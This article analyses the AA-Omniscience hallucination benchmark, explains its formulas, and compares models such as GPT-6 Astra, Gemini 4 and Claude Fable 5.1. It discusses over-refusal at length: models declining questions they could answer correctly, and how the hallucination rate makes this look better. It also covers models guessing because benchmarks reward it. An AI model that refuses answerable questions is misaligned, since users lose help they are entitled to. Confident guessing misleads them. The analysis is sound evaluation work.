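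If N is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, the three scores are

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 81% applies to the other 61%, which means it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. This figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and the models can't search.

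The index uses the same values as TruthRL's reward (+1/0/−1), so its break-even confidence is 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 (36% against 39%) but gave far fewer wrong answers.

### A lower rate without more knowledge

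The two imaginary models from the previous section show how declining affects these scores. Model A declines questions at random, while Model B mainly declines those it used to get wrong.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | 40 / 60 / 0 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 36 / 30 / 34 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 38% | 47% |
| Index | −20 | −10 | +6 |

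Neither version has learned any new facts, yet the hallucination rate falls by more than half in both. The rate is lower for A, the worse model, because the denominator grows each time a model refuses a question it would have answered correctly. Over-refusal therefore makes the rate look better. The index avoids this problem and ranks B higher.

Learning a fact can also raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although it still makes 22 errors.

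This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of that ranking and the hallucination rate for 5%. In the example, learning the fact adds 0.10 points through accuracy and removes 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the score falls slightly. Unlike most benchmarks, the ranking gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, but replacing the two components with the AA-Omniscience index would avoid this side effect.

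A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. At the start of November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The table also includes Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate. Some of the figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

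| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, much lower than the 11% in the table. The 11% comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, which has a rate of 4% in the same Artificial Analysis article. Voss may instead have divided Carbon's wrong answers by all questions, which gives about 4.6%.

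Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same index, but Fable 5.1 gave about 20 more correct answers and about 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. These differences cancel out when a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. People who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but others would probably prefer Argon.

The ranking depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 comes first and Argon last. If each error subtracts three points, Carbon scores about 44, Argon 42, Opus 5.5 13 and Fable 5.1 2. Argon overtakes Carbon when the penalty for an error is about four times the reward for a correct answer, which corresponds to a break-even confidence of 80%.

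Scores from the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new ones, Argon's rate was 4% and GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were too easy or already public, added others, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. A model that rarely guesses makes few errors of its own, so faulty questions may have caused a large share of the errors counted against Argon on the old version. Google may also have changed the model between the two tests.

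### More knowledge or more declining?

OpenAI's models have changed in both ways. The table compares three of them on the old questions and again includes some figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |

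From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, errors fell because the model answered many more questions correctly. Most of this gain had come by GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57% according to Artificial Analysis. Although OpenAI's researchers had argued in 2025 that developers should stop rewarding guesses, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined a question it couldn't answer correctly. Its hallucination rate was therefore higher than GPT-5's, even though it made fewer errors.

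GPT-6 Astra reversed this. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while its accuracy rose by four points. Per 100 questions, it made about 19 fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. On balance, about four of these became correct answers and 15 became refusals or partly correct answers, so most of the reduction in errors came from answering less often. The gain in knowledge may be larger than four points, because GPT-6 Astra may decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

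The hallucination rate rose again in the next version. On the new questions, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. It also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The higher rate may not mean more errors. If accuracy had risen from 63% to 69%, for example, both models would have got about 18% of all questions wrong.

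GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is a clearer example of a model declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it scored −1 on the index, up from −36 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and that its hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower because it abstained more often.

These figures also imply that GLM-5 gave fewer correct answers. GLM-4.7 can't have got more than 32% right, because a model with 32% right and every other question wrong has an index of 32 − 68 = −36, and a higher accuracy would raise it. For any accuracy up to that limit, the published changes require GLM-5's accuracy to be at least about two points lower. If GLM-4.7 got 29% right and 65% wrong, for instance, GLM-5 must have got about 25% right and 26% wrong. By the index this is a large improvement, since GLM-5 gave 39 fewer wrong answers and only four fewer correct ones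 per 100 questions, but it doesn't show that GLM-5 knew more.

Google's models first became more cautious and then less so. On the old questions, Argon's accuracy was 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Argon was far stronger overall. Argon probably declined some questions it could have answered correctly. On the new questions, Carbon gave about 12 or 13 more answers than Argon per 100 questions, and about 10 of the extra answers were correct. If the two models had the same knowledge, Argon was too cautious for a test with a break-even confidence of 50%. But Carbon may also have learned more facts.

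### Why the scores don't reveal the reward

A new model can differ from the previous one in its size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and rewards, and developers rarely say which of these changed its answers. GPT-6 Astra may have declined more often because OpenAI penalised wrong answers, but supervised examples of "I don't know" could have had the same effect. Training the model to follow instructions more closely could also have made it decline more often, even with the same reward for factual questions, because the test tells models to abstain when they are unsure.

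Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 and Argon may have learned different facts in pretraining, and their test settings can also affect the results. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, list GPT-5 separately at different levels of reasoning effort. To isolate the effect of a reward, a developer would need to train copies of the same model that differ only in the reward, as Wei and colleagues did with TruthRL.

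Outsiders without access to the training could still measure over-refusal more directly by running AA-Omniscience twice, once with its usual instructions and once with an instruction to answer every question. A similar check on a model trained with Binary RAR showed that it could still answer as accurately as before training. Argon declined or only partly answered roughly 50 of every 100 questions, and the second run would show how many of those it could have answered correctly.
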